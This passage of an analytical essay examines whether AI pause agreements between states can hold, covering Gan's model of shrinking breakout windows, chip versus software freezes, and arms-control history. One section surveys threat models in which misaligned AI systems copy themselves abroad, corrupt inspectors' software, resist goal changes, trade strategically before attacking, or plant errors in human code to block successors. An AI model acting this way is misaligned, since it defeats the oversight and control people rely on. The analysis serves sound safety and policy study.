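| Isolate the auditors, who send out only an occasional yes or no | 7% | 0% |

In the most secretive version, a secret project learns little, but the public has to trust a few isolated people about everything. Publication lets thousands of outside researchers look for danger, but it also gives the secret project more than a third of all progress.

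Openness between governments can also reduce everyone else's privacy. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that taps on data centers would give governments physical access to nearly everything people do with AI. For only 100,000 H100-equivalents of consumer use, Plan A would guarantee that no records are kept, while it would allow up to 100 billion without that guarantee. One of the plan's authors replied that the plan would still work if a much larger share were private.

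### What no inspection of compute shows

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that AI has no measurement for harmful abilities comparable to those nuclear inspectors use. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked identical from outside, but a treaty banned only the SS-20, so inspectors told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. With AI, a chip count shows how much computation a state could do, and a tap may show that it trained a model, but neither shows what the model will be able to do once someone gives it better tools or instructions.

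New algorithms are even harder to detect. A few researchers can develop one with a whiteboard and a small number of legal chips, and its importance may not be obvious until somebody runs it at scale. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a reader worries that a secret project could find a design as efficient as the human brain, and estimates that 1.5 million H100-equivalents could run at least 1.5 million such minds. In the comments on Zvi's introduction to the plan, someone replies that radical new designs have rarely worked with so little compute. That is a reason to think such a discovery is unlikely in any given year, but no inspector could confirm that it hadn't happened.

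Inspections reveal even less about intentions. Even after reading the same code, one country's experts may see a new training method as a medical breakthrough while the other's see it as the start of an intelligence explosion. By contrast, radar detects a missile launch within minutes, and both sides know what it means. Inspections may also fail to reveal that a government plans to leave the agreement in five years, since it has good reason to pass every inspection until then.

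## How growing computing power weakens a pause over time

If two countries agreed to stop training better models but kept building data centers to serve customers, either could resume research two years later at a much faster pace than before, and the other would have less time to notice and respond. Their agreement might no longer protect them by then, even if both had honestly passed every inspection.

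Gan quantifies this problem in *Agreements Have a Clock*, which presents the economic model behind the 32% minimum detection rate mentioned earlier. In the model, a pause that both countries initially want to keep can later stop being worthwhile, even though neither has cheated.

### Why the response window shrinks

The model has a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both pause their research but keep adding chips, so their compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so each country's capacity for research doubles every year.

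Suppose the follower secretly resumes work on the first day of the pause while the leader makes no progress. The follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice the original lead. At first, about 81% of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, but fewer of those ideas remain as it gets closer. It has to close the last part of the gap with its own research, which gets faster as compute grows. A secret project that starts after a year of compliance therefore needs 8.61 months to catch up, and one that starts after two years needs 5.74.

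The gap between the two countries' models stays the same throughout, so a government that compared the best models on each side would see no change. In Powell's account of war, by contrast, a declining state can see its rival growing stronger.

A fixed deadline for inspectors can therefore become useless. Suppose the agreement requires them to find any breakout within a year, which is about right at the start. If a breakout begins in month 12 and they find it ten months later, they have met the deadline, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they found it.

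### Two limits on monitoring

Gan's example uses payoffs of 3.2 for a successful breakout (T), 2.5 for mutual compliance (C), 1.0 for a race (R) and 0.6 for waiting while the rival advances (S). Let m be the strength of the monitoring, measured as the average number of times a month that it would uncover a breakout in progress, and let w be the response window in months. The chance of uncovering a breakout in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating stops being profitable when that chance reaches 32%, which requires

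m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)].

The number ξ measures the temptation to break out, and with these payoffs it is ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. With a 12-month window, monitoring can be weak enough to take 31 months on average to uncover a breakout. If the window shrinks to 5.74 months, monitoring has to be about twice as strong.

The countries also have to be willing to pay for it. Each gains C − R, or 1.5, by complying instead of racing, and will not accept monitoring that costs more than that. If each unit of m costs a country η, then

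m ≤ (C − R)/η.

Gan sets η at 27, so m can be at most 0.056. Monitoring can satisfy both limits only if the window is at least as long as the *critical window*, ηξ/(C − R) = 27 × 0.383/1.5 ≈ 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff from complying, after that cost | Payoff from racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
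| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The agreement is supportable until month 18.9, when the window reaches 6.89 months. In month 24, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but both countries would rather race than pay for the inspectors.

Under a more cautious standard, the agreement would cost each country more than it gains from the first day. Cutting a determined violator's chance of success from 68% to 10% requires an m of ln(10)/12, or 0.19, at a cost of 5.2 to each country. That is more than three times what either gains from the agreement, so the cost of monitoring would have to fall by about 70% for the countries to break even.

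### What drives the date

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost to illustrate the model, without evidence for their values, so month 18.9 is not a forecast of when a real treaty would fail. The direction is more certain than the date, because in the model the window always shrinks toward zero if compute grows and nothing else changes. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results.

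| Assumption | Last month in which the agreement is supportable |
|---|---|
| Original example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs one month to restart research | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart research | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
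| The leader would win 55% of the control in a race, instead of half | 10.8 |
| Full-speed progress to top-expert AI takes 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |

Matched safety research helps without slowing the follower. In Gan's simulation, it lowers the risk of catastrophe in a 36-month pause by 32%. Applying the same cut to the risk in the payoffs raises C from 2.5 to 2.6, which makes complying worth more. Each country is then less tempted to break out, and both are willing to pay for more monitoring. The critical window falls to 5.44 months, or to 3.45 months if monitoring is cheap. In the cheap-monitoring case, the agreement lasts until the time left in the planned pause is shorter than a breakout would take.

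Some of the model's assumptions favor the agreement. Inspectors raise no false alarms, and a country that learns of a breakout in time can always get back to an even race. Gan also solves the model at each date as if compliance would last from then until the end. Two governments that expected the agreement to collapse in month 19 would value compliance in month 18 at less than 2.5, so the agreement might collapse sooner. But a chance to renew it could give them more reason to keep it.

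The model's assumption about what counts as winning is harsher, because it treats a follower that overtakes the paused leader as having won. But even if the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the leader still reaches top-expert AI first, in month 39.6. Breaking out helps the follower only if it can use its temporary lead before then. The model also fixes the leader's window for a breakout at 12 months, although growing computing power would help the leader cheat too.

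Fear of catastrophe can also affect when an agreement becomes possible. If governments believed the simulation's figure of an 80% risk in a race, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart after discovering a breakout, so its threat to restart would not be credible until 6.1 months of safety research had made a race less dangerous. The agreement could therefore be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

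Ending the pause early to avoid these problems would leave a higher risk of catastrophe. In the simulation, a 12-month mutual pause lowers the risk from 80% to 27%, and a 24-month pause lowers it to 7%. Those figures assume that the first country to finish its work also ends the danger from the other's AI. If each country's AI stays dangerous until that country finishes its own work, the 24-month pause leaves the risk at 79%.

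### Rivals that start level

If two countries are equally advanced, a secret project puts the violator ahead at once. The response window then depends on how big a lead has to be before it is decisive. Gan measures that lead as Δ, the number of months of full-speed progress it would have taken at the start of the pause. After d months of compliance, the window is

(1/γ) × ln[1 + (e^(γΔ) − 1) × e^(−γd)],

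where γ is the monthly growth rate of research capacity. When that capacity doubles every year and a 12-month lead is decisive, the formula simplifies to 12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−d/12)). The window is 12 months at the start, 12 × log₂(1.5) ≈ 7.02 months after a year and 3.86 months after two. It reaches the critical 6.89 months in month 12.4, about half a year earlier than in the original example. If a six-month lead is decisive, the window is too short from the beginning.

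A follower can also be close in compute while behind in capability. If it is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader, and relies entirely on its own research, it catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the original example, and neither country would pay for that much. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could at least begin. Export controls and better security that hold a follower back therefore lengthen the window, while sharing chips or algorithms to make an agreement fairer shortens it.

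### How fast compute is growing

A six-month doubling means that compute grows fourfold a year. Gan's variable is the total stock of chips, which Epoch AI estimates has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It also finds that the record for the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

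Gan therefore assumes somewhat faster growth than in the recent past, and growth in the stock will slow toward a nine-month doubling if additions keep growing at their present rate. In the formula for equal rivals with a 12-month decisive lead, the last supportable date is about month 14 with a seven-month doubling and about month 17 with a nine-month doubling, instead of month 12.4. Growth could slow further. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, an Epoch AI analysis, estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time needed to build it.

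Counting chips can also understate how quickly a breakout would get easier. AI agents would probably do much of the research involved, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run them grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Agent capacity therefore doubled about every five and a half months, slightly faster than Gan assumes for compute.

Better algorithms weaken a pause further. The earlier estimate that they cut the compute needed for training by a factor of three each year is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that the factor could be ten or more, while *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts it at about 3.5. If research on algorithms continued during a pause and each gain counted like extra chips, effective compute would grow almost ninefold a year (2.5 × 3.5). The agreement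 between equal rivals would then be supportable only until about month 9, instead of month 17.

### When stored-up progress arrives at once

OpenAI may have demonstrated this on a small scale in 2026. Pachocki (2026) published the company's record of *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward. At the later rate, the loss falls more in nine months than it would have in five years at the earlier rate.

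In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that the acceleration came after OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI then fixed the problem and used the research and chips it had accumulated in the meantime. gw does not claim to know that this is what happened. The acceleration might also be partly an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports this worry of Toby Ord's but doubts it. If gw's explanation is right, a delay that nobody intended as a pause was followed by several years' worth of progress in months.

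Pachocki wants developers to use loss to set common limits on progress. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with Anthropic's loss curve and pointed to drawbacks of such limits. Lorica (2026) describes two of them in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Developers held at a limit would try to get more out of later stages of training, which the measure leaves out. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability scale and o3 scored 149. Developers could also spend the waiting time finding better training methods, then use them all together when the limit rose or somebody broke it.

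### Dry tinder

Plan A would hold software back while compute keeps growing, which Davidson's Forethought essay compares to a city that stops a fire outside its gates and then fills itself with dry tinder. By the plan's own projections, total compute would increase about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion would therefore be about 25 times faster in 2033 (5²) and roughly 600 times faster in 2040 (5⁴), reducing a year to the two weeks or single day mentioned earlier.

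These estimates depend heavily on the returns to extra compute. With Gan's square-root rule, the same growth would make research 10 times faster by 2033 and 100 times faster by 2040, so the explosion would take about five weeks in 2033 and less than four days in 2040. The six-day response in the earlier example would be too late in 2040 under either estimate.

Plan A would slow the growth of compute after 2033. At the midpoint of the projected range, compute would double about every 18 months. At that rate, Gan's formula for equal rivals with a 12-month decisive lead gives a last supportable date of about month 31, roughly halfway through a five-year pause. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the plan also allows the pause to continue indefinitely if nobody has worked out how to align superintelligence, so computing power could keep accumulating.

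New algorithms would also weaken a pause. Companies could keep publishing them, but the body that runs the agreement would decide which were too dangerous to use. A violator could start using all the forbidden ones almost immediately. Its rivals could destroy its data centers under MACD, but it would keep its knowledge. Over time, more companies and countries would also acquire enough chips and software to attempt an intelligence explosion.

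How much harm this does depends on what would have happened without the pause. If an uncontrolled intelligence explosion were already almost certain to kill everyone, making it faster could add little to the risk. But a shortage of compute might have prevented the explosion, and the pause would then remove that obstacle. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, called an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". AI labor had already roughly doubled the speed of progress without running short of compute, but he thought a shortage could still matter later.

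### Freezing chips instead of software

Davidson's alternative is to ban new chips and chip factories, then let software advance slowly. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon*, AI that can complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate arrives in 2033 instead of 2029 under an illustrative slowdown in compute growth. The forecast came before the acceleration of 2026, so the dates are less useful than the four-year delay, which suggests that limiting hardware could slow progress substantially.

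The main drawback of building AI with less compute is that the AI might be harder to oversee. Developers with plenty of compute can run very large models that reason in text people can read, but those with less might turn to smaller models that reason in "neuralese", internal signals that people can't read. Davidson expects developers will eventually have to make such systems safe anyway. He is unsure whether it is better to do this early with help from weaker AI, or later with help from stronger AI that took far more chips to build.

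Software also leaks more easily than hardware. If algorithms became 3.5 times as efficient each year and a secret project obtained them all, then after three years a million hidden chips could do what 43 million could have done at the start. Better security would help, and so would algorithms that work only at a scale no secret project could reach. Developers could also design their software to run badly on chips other than their own.

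Software progress, even if slow, would also shorten the response window. In Gan's model, AI at the level of top human experts does research ten times as fast as AI that has just automated programming, even with the same compute. A country that broke out of the pause later would therefore start with better AI researchers, even if it had no more chips. Freezing hardware would slow the shrinking of the window, but only freezing software as well would come close to stopping it.

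Davidson leans toward starting with software because that choice is easier to reverse. If unreadable AI proved unsafe, countries could build more chips, though slowly. If they had started with hardware and the inspections then proved unreliable, they would have to destroy data centers and factories that their economies depended on. This is a good reason to delay a huge buildup of chips until inspectors can catch and stop a breakout quickly, but it does not apply to leaks, because nobody can take back an algorithm that a secret project has copied.

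In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a near-term limit on the share of compute that companies spend on making AI more capable, with the rest going to customers and safety research. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which they think is probably too little unless a more durable agreement follows. In their example, capability research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%. Because the company keeps its chips, it could more than triple its compute for capability research by abandoning the limit.

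### Whether breaking out becomes more rewarding

These cases suggest judging any proposed end state by whether the gain from breaking out rises, falls or stays flat while everyone complies. That gain should reflect the chance of success as well as the size of the prize. It rises during a pause if computing power keeps growing. A freeze on chips and algorithms would keep it roughly flat. It could fall if defenses improved faster than the means of attack, or if a country became less able to turn a lead into control over others.

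An arrangement is self-enforcing over time if breaking out would still leave the violator worse off after decades of growth in compute and knowledge, even if the rules were never tightened. If the gain from breaking out rises but the parties can keep up with it, the arrangement is maintained rather than self-enforcing. They might cap the number of chips, shorten the deadline for inspectors each year, or schedule a restart before the response window gets too short. If the gain outgrows what they can or will do, the arrangement comes to depend on forbearance.

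The parties could measure the change by estimating each year how long a breakout would take with the chips and algorithms available at the time. Tracking only the gap between their best models could mislead them, because that gap can stay constant while the response window shrinks. Relying on Gan's date could make them too pessimistic, because cheaper monitoring or slower chip production could extend an agreement well beyond month 18.9.

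Years of perfect compliance can be misleading too. If inspectors keep the level of monitoring that was just enough at the start of Gan's example, their chance of catching a breakout in time falls from 32% on the first day to 24% after one year and 17% after two. A government that planned to cheat would therefore do best to comply for the first two years.

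## When AI systems could themselves break the arrangement

Even if two governments want to keep an agreement, an AI system that one of them owns might have reasons to break it. The system might copy itself onto computers abroad or corrupt the software that inspectors rely on. Threats against its owner would deter it only if it cared what happened to the owner. A balance among states is therefore not enough for stability once AI systems have aims of their own and some means of pursuing them.

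In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) treat this as a game between humans and *misaligned* AI systems, meaning ones that pursue goals people don't want. They focus on moderately powerful systems, which have some chance of escaping human control but might lose a fight. People can switch off weaker systems, and much stronger ones would win regardless of the law.

### Why both sides would attack

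Under current law, an AI system is its developer's property. If a company's AI shares 40% of the company's goals, the company will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. Once replaced, the old system could achieve none of its own goals, so it has reason to resist and to strike at anyone who might help the company. Salib and Goldstein note that, in tests, existing models have resisted attempts to change their goals.

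The payoffs are 1,000 times those in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 5,000 for attacking alone, 3,000 if both hold back, 1,000 if both attack, and 0 if only the other side attacks. Both sides therefore attack, and a successful attack leaves nobody to retaliate later. Criminal penalties for AI systems wouldn't help, because a system that already expects to be deleted has nothing left to lose.

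A legal right not to be deleted would solve the problem only if it left both sides better off and the AI trusted humans to honor it. In Salib and Goldstein's example, humans still make the AI work for them but treat it better, so they get 3,500 and it gets 1,500. The AI prefers that to the 1,000 it would get from fighting, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But if a lone attacker gets 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such deal is possible, because humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to keep the AI obedient, which would leave them with less than 3,000. Humans also give something up for as long as they honor the right, so the AI has reason to doubt that they will.

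### Making peace pay through trade

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small exchanges, such as a vaccine design in return for computing time. If each exchange gives each side a payoff of 3, then 1,667 exchanges give each side 5,001, which is more than either could get by attacking.

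This calculation gives future trade as much weight as present trade. Discounting would limit the total value of trade at any given yearly rate, not merely increase the number of exchanges required, as Salib and Goldstein say. If each side gives next year's payoff a weight of 0.9, then 100 exchanges a year are worth only 3,000 in total, even if they continue forever. Trade would need at least 167 exchanges a year to be worth more than 5,000. The model also keeps the prize for attacking at 5,000, although trade would make both sides richer and leave an attacker more to seize.

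Even when trade is worth more than an attack, each side will attack if it expects the other to. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000, a side needs at least a 50% chance that the other will trade before it will do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, a 17% chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein therefore favor granting rights early, while AI systems are still too weak to demand them. Humans would be giving up value they could have taken, which makes their intentions more believable. *Consider granting AIs freedom* adds that AI systems with rights might negotiate openly over aims that humans don't welcome instead of hiding them.

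Some evidence suggests that trade promotes peace among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But neither side in those conflicts could replace the other's workers by copying itself.

### If AI systems stop needing people

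An AI might hire people even if it could do every job better. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. She could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in billings, so she pays an accountant $300. An AI that is short of chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers and save the chips for something it values more.

This works only if people don't use up whatever the AI is short of. People can live without AI chips, but they need energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

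Having something to sell also doesn't guarantee a living. An AI won't pay a person more than it would cost the AI to do the job. If computing prices keep falling at the rates Forethought gives, computing power similar to a human brain's will cost between 3 cents and $1.70 an hour by 2032. Wages for work that AI could do might then fall below the price of food. The hopeful case requires chips to stay scarce and valuable, as they do for Salib and Goldstein's imaginary AI, whose goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible and which can always use more computing power.

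An AI that expected people to become useless in ten years would not have to attack today. If it values a gain next year at 0.9 of the same gain today, delaying a 5,000 prize by a year lowers the prize's present value by 500. It therefore does best to keep trading until trade brings in less than 500 a year, and then attack. People who expected this would have reason to attack first, like the declining state in Powell's account of war.

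Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. AI systems could not buy weapons or improve themselves without oversight, and they would have to record how they used their computing power. Penalties would reflect how much power an AI system could gain from a violation, even if the violation had done no harm yet. Humans could also build a "dead hand" that would cripple the production of advanced chips after an AI takeover. This would badly hurt the AI, while most human computing would continue on ordinary hardware. Even at best, peace through trade would need upkeep, because all of these measures do.

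*The case for AI property rights* gives a reason for AI systems to show restraint even if they don't need human labor. AI systems that own property would hesitate to take it from humans, because each might be the next to lose its own. This could work if there are many AI systems and they are unsure whether they can trust one another. It fails if they can agree on a rule that protects every AI and no human, and AIs are easy to tell apart from humans.

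### Why an AI might not want a stronger successor

These dangers get worse as AI systems get stronger, and many accounts of AI risk assume that a capable system would try to improve itself. Gans (2017) argues in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* that it might choose not to. His example is an AI that wants only to make paperclips. To seize other people's resources, it would first have to switch on a second AI that specializes in gaining power. The second AI would be stronger and would want the resources for itself, so the first would end up with no paperclips. The first AI therefore does better to leave the second off and trade for materials. It would still switch on research assistants, which don't gain power and so couldn't take its resources.

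The result depends on the assumptions that the first AI cannot give its successor the same aims and cannot become stronger without creating a separate system. If it could improve itself and keep its original goal, it might take everything, according to Gans's own model.

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib 2024) extends the argument to an AI that changes itself. Training can produce *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system learns a goal that only correlated with the intended one during training. An AI rewarded for making paperclips might come to value bending metal. If it trained a stronger version in the same way, that version might come to value casting metal instead. The new version would make more paperclips, but the first AI would consider it a dangerous failure.

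Salib thinks AI systems will probably learn to recognize this risk before they learn to improve themselves, and will learn to align an improved version last. He predicts that progress will level off for a time around human ability, if the systems have any influence over it. The speedup that Davidson attributes to AI labor is only weak evidence against this prediction, because people were directing the work.

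The argument fails once an AI can align its successor. Salib replies that if this is easy, humans will probably have learned to align AI too. If it is hard, humans and AI systems will be racing to solve the same problem, and the restraint lasts only until an AI solves it.

An AI might also gamble before then. Suppose it can achieve 1 unit of its goal by itself, while a successor would achieve 100 if it shared the goal and nothing if it didn't. Building the successor is worthwhile if the chance that it shares the goal is above 1%. An AI that expects its owner to delete it next month has even less to lose, so secure rights might make AIs less likely to take this gamble.

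Salib suggests that the first few AI systems able to improve themselves could agree not to, and that they might put errors in humans' data and code to stop them from building stronger systems. The result would be a pause on superintelligence that humans had not chosen and could not inspect.

### When the strong protect the weak

If superintelligence arrives anyway, courts may be unable to restrain it. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) asks when such an AI would spare people it does not care about. In the model, the AI wants zinc that people own. It buys the zinc instead of stealing it if people can punish theft and are better off punishing it than letting it go.

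Suppose instead that the AI is too strong to punish and people have nowhere to flee. It could take everything, which might bring it 100 now but only 5 a year afterward, because people would have little reason to produce more. Or it could tax them and collect 30 every year. Taxing is the better choice if the AI values a payoff next year at least (100 − 30)/(100 − 5), or about 0.74, times as much as the same payoff now. Thompson expects an AI with no natural lifespan to be patient enough. Rival AIs would have a similar effect, since an AI that took too much would drive people to the others, unless the AIs colluded.

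Even an AI with only one chance to take something might hold back. People could produce just enough to live on, leaving little to steal, and make more only if the AI paid in advance. If trade is worth 50 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 40, the AI would pay in advance as long as it values later delivery at least 80% as much as immediate delivery.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an impatient AI, no way to punish it and no way to escape. But in the tax example, if the AI's machines could replace the people and earn 40 a year from the seized land, taking everything would bring it 100 now and 40 a year afterward. That beats a tax of 30 however patient the AI is. Thompson suggests that a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal, and that people could pay it to limit side effects such as pollution. It might still want the land and sunlight that people need,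 and they would have little to pay it with.

An AI that needs people won't necessarily treat them well, either. Thompson accepts that the same reasoning could lead an AI to enslave people and give them food and schooling because healthy, educated slaves produce more. In such a world, people's survival might be self-enforcing, but their freedom would depend on the AI's forbearance.

### An order that AI systems enforce

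Thompson thinks a dominant AI might limit its own power, for example with a fixed tax rate, because people who trusted the limit would produce more. Human rulers have done the same. States could go further by creating an AI solely to enforce an agreement. Salib and Goldstein's point about contracts applies to such an AI, because no party can credibly promise not to capture or destroy the institution that enforces its promises. The AI would therefore have to be able to withstand the strongest party.

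Such an enforcer might make firmer commitments than any human could. A president can't prove what she will want in five years or bind whoever replaces her. Salib suggests that AI systems could show one another their plans by exposing their code, and that exact copies could predict each other's behavior. Two rival states could train an enforcer together, examine it and keep identical copies in both countries. Each copy would accept a change only if both states had signed it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman rely on similar copying in their case for institutions that last millions of years. The enforcer could also be an AI trained to want to obey the law, as in a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that Salib and Goldstein cite.

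States can rely on the commitment only as far as they know the enforcer's goals, and Salib notes that nobody can yet read a model's learned goals from its billions of parameters. Its behavior can also be misleading. In an experiment Salib describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests with keys. Chests outnumbered keys in training, so it learned to collect every key. When they gave it twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it didn't need. An enforcer trained on accurate inspection reports might similarly learn to punish whomever the inspectors accuse, and nobody would notice until someone forged a report.

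The states also have to decide who can change the enforcer. Suppose five governments oversee it, and each has an independent 10% chance of wanting to misuse it. If any one of them can rewrite it, the chance of misuse is about 41%. Requiring all five to agree makes misuse very unlikely, but if each also has an independent 10% chance of refusing a necessary repair, the chance that at least one blocks it is also about 41%. If changes need the approval of any three, both risks fall below 1%. A crisis that pushed several governments the same way would raise these risks.

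An enforcer strong enough to defeat every state could also rule them all. By the definition used so far, everyone would depend on its restraint, however well it behaved. The definition doesn't count a leader's conscience as a safeguard, because the next leader may have a different one. If states could verify an AI's aims and ensure they never changed, its restraint would be closer to a physical limit than to a choice it could reverse. Nobody can do this yet, so a narrower enforcer is safer. One that could only withhold the coded messages that keep AI chips running would have much less power to abuse than one that controlled weapons or automated retaliation. Several enforcers could watch one another, but the openness that helps AI systems keep agreements could also help them conspire.

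### Judging an arrangement that includes AI systems

An arrangement is self-enforcing against AI systems if even a badly misaligned AI would lose by breaking it, including after the AI no longer needed human labor. It is maintained if the AI would lose only while people keep up their defenses, their oversight or the trade that makes them useful to it. If an AI could take over and would gain by it, the arrangement depends on the AI's forbearance. Evidence that the AI is aligned makes forbearance more likely, but the arrangement stays in this third class unless people can also show that the AI's aims will stay the same.

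A misaligned AI won't necessarily attack, since it may have good reasons to trade with people for years. But an AI that plans to attack once people are no longer useful has the same reasons to trade until then, so we can't tell from a long record of honest trade whether an AI plans to attack.

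## What past and present restraints show

A clean record is no better a guide to a government's motives than to an AI system's, but a government's reasons often come out later, when archives open or officials defect. We can therefore use past agreements to check the tests, by asking whether a careful observer could have predicted how each one would turn out.

### A treaty that paid its members

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap chemicals in refrigerators, spray cans and foam that were destroying the ozone layer. The trade sanctions mentioned earlier made it less attractive for a country to stay out and keep making CFCs while others paid to protect everyone. Members later set up a fund to help poorer countries switch. Companies were also developing substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and it expected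 to sell their replacements.

Some countries had little reason to cheat. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the cuts would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, even if no other country made cuts.

After the worldwide ban on production took effect in 2010, some factories in eastern China secretly used one of the chemicals, CFC-11, to make insulating foam. Emissions began rising in about 2012, scientists reported the increase in 2018, and emissions fell after China cracked down. Six years of cheating did limited damage because the ozone layer recovers over decades and foam makers could not use their profits to overpower the countries enforcing the treaty.

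### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing or stockpiling germ weapons. It has no inspectors, but a member can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The United States gave up little by accepting the ban on biological weapons. President Nixon had already ended the American program in 1969, the country had nuclear weapons, and it had good reason to discourage a cheap weapon that weaker states might copy. Soviet leaders suspected that the Americans were hiding a program, and they saw that a secret program of their own could give them weapons nobody else was preparing for. They expanded their work after signing, much of it inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. The treaty was therefore close to self-enforcing for the United States, but it depended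 on the Soviet Union choosing not to build weapons it had reason to want.

In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American scientists disagreed about whether to believe them. Much stronger evidence of a biological weapons program came in 1989, when the senior scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the program in 1992.

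This history is discouraging for anyone who relies on whistleblowers. In the earlier example, each person who knew about a secret project had a 0.5% chance per year of telling an outsider. Biopreparat existed for about 15 years before Pasechnik defected. If it employed 30,000 people throughout, that is one important defector in 450,000 person-years, a rate more than 2,000 times lower. Many employees knew only their own part of the work, so the rate among the well informed was higher, but 0.5% was still far too optimistic for a closed society.

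### Two nuclear treaties with a way out

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep their missile defenses very small. A country that broke the treaty and built an effective defense could have attacked without fearing retaliation. But the defenses of the time were easy to overwhelm with extra missiles, so neither side gave up much. The United States shut down its only permitted site in 1976, within months of completing it.

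Cheating was also hard to hide. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in a part of Siberia where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and took the radar down before it ever became operational.

The treaty survived this breach but ended when one party's goals changed. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice required to withdraw. He wanted defenses against countries such as North Korea, which had never been a party, and Russia was too weak to impose serious consequences for leaving. Russia dropped out of another arms treaty the day after the withdrawal took effect, and later developed the Poseidon torpedo mentioned earlier.

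New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. Its term was ten years, with one possible extension of up to five. In the repeated game described earlier, a known final year undermines cooperation from the start, but the limits more or less held until the treaty expired in February 2026. American officials saw no large breach, although they thought Russia might have gone slightly over the limit in 2024. A deadline does much less harm when there is little to gain by exceeding the limits, and a few hundred more warheads would have gained either country little because both already had forces that could survive an attack.

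The inspections ended long before the limits did. The two countries suspended them in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia stopped taking part in the treaty in 2023 during its war in Ukraine. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), Washington also broke off its strategic stability talks with Moscow after the invasion of Ukraine, and China declined to follow up a November 2023 meeting on nuclear arms because of American arms transfers to Taiwan.

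Since the expiry, the two countries have had no agreed limit. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the old limits for a year if the United States did the same. But in July a Russian diplomat quoted by Mamrov (2026), in *Гатилов*, complained that Washington had ignored Moscow's proposals and was ready to put stored warheads back on its missiles, though it had not announced an increase. DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, reported that in late September the Kremlin's spokesman was still saying talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday".

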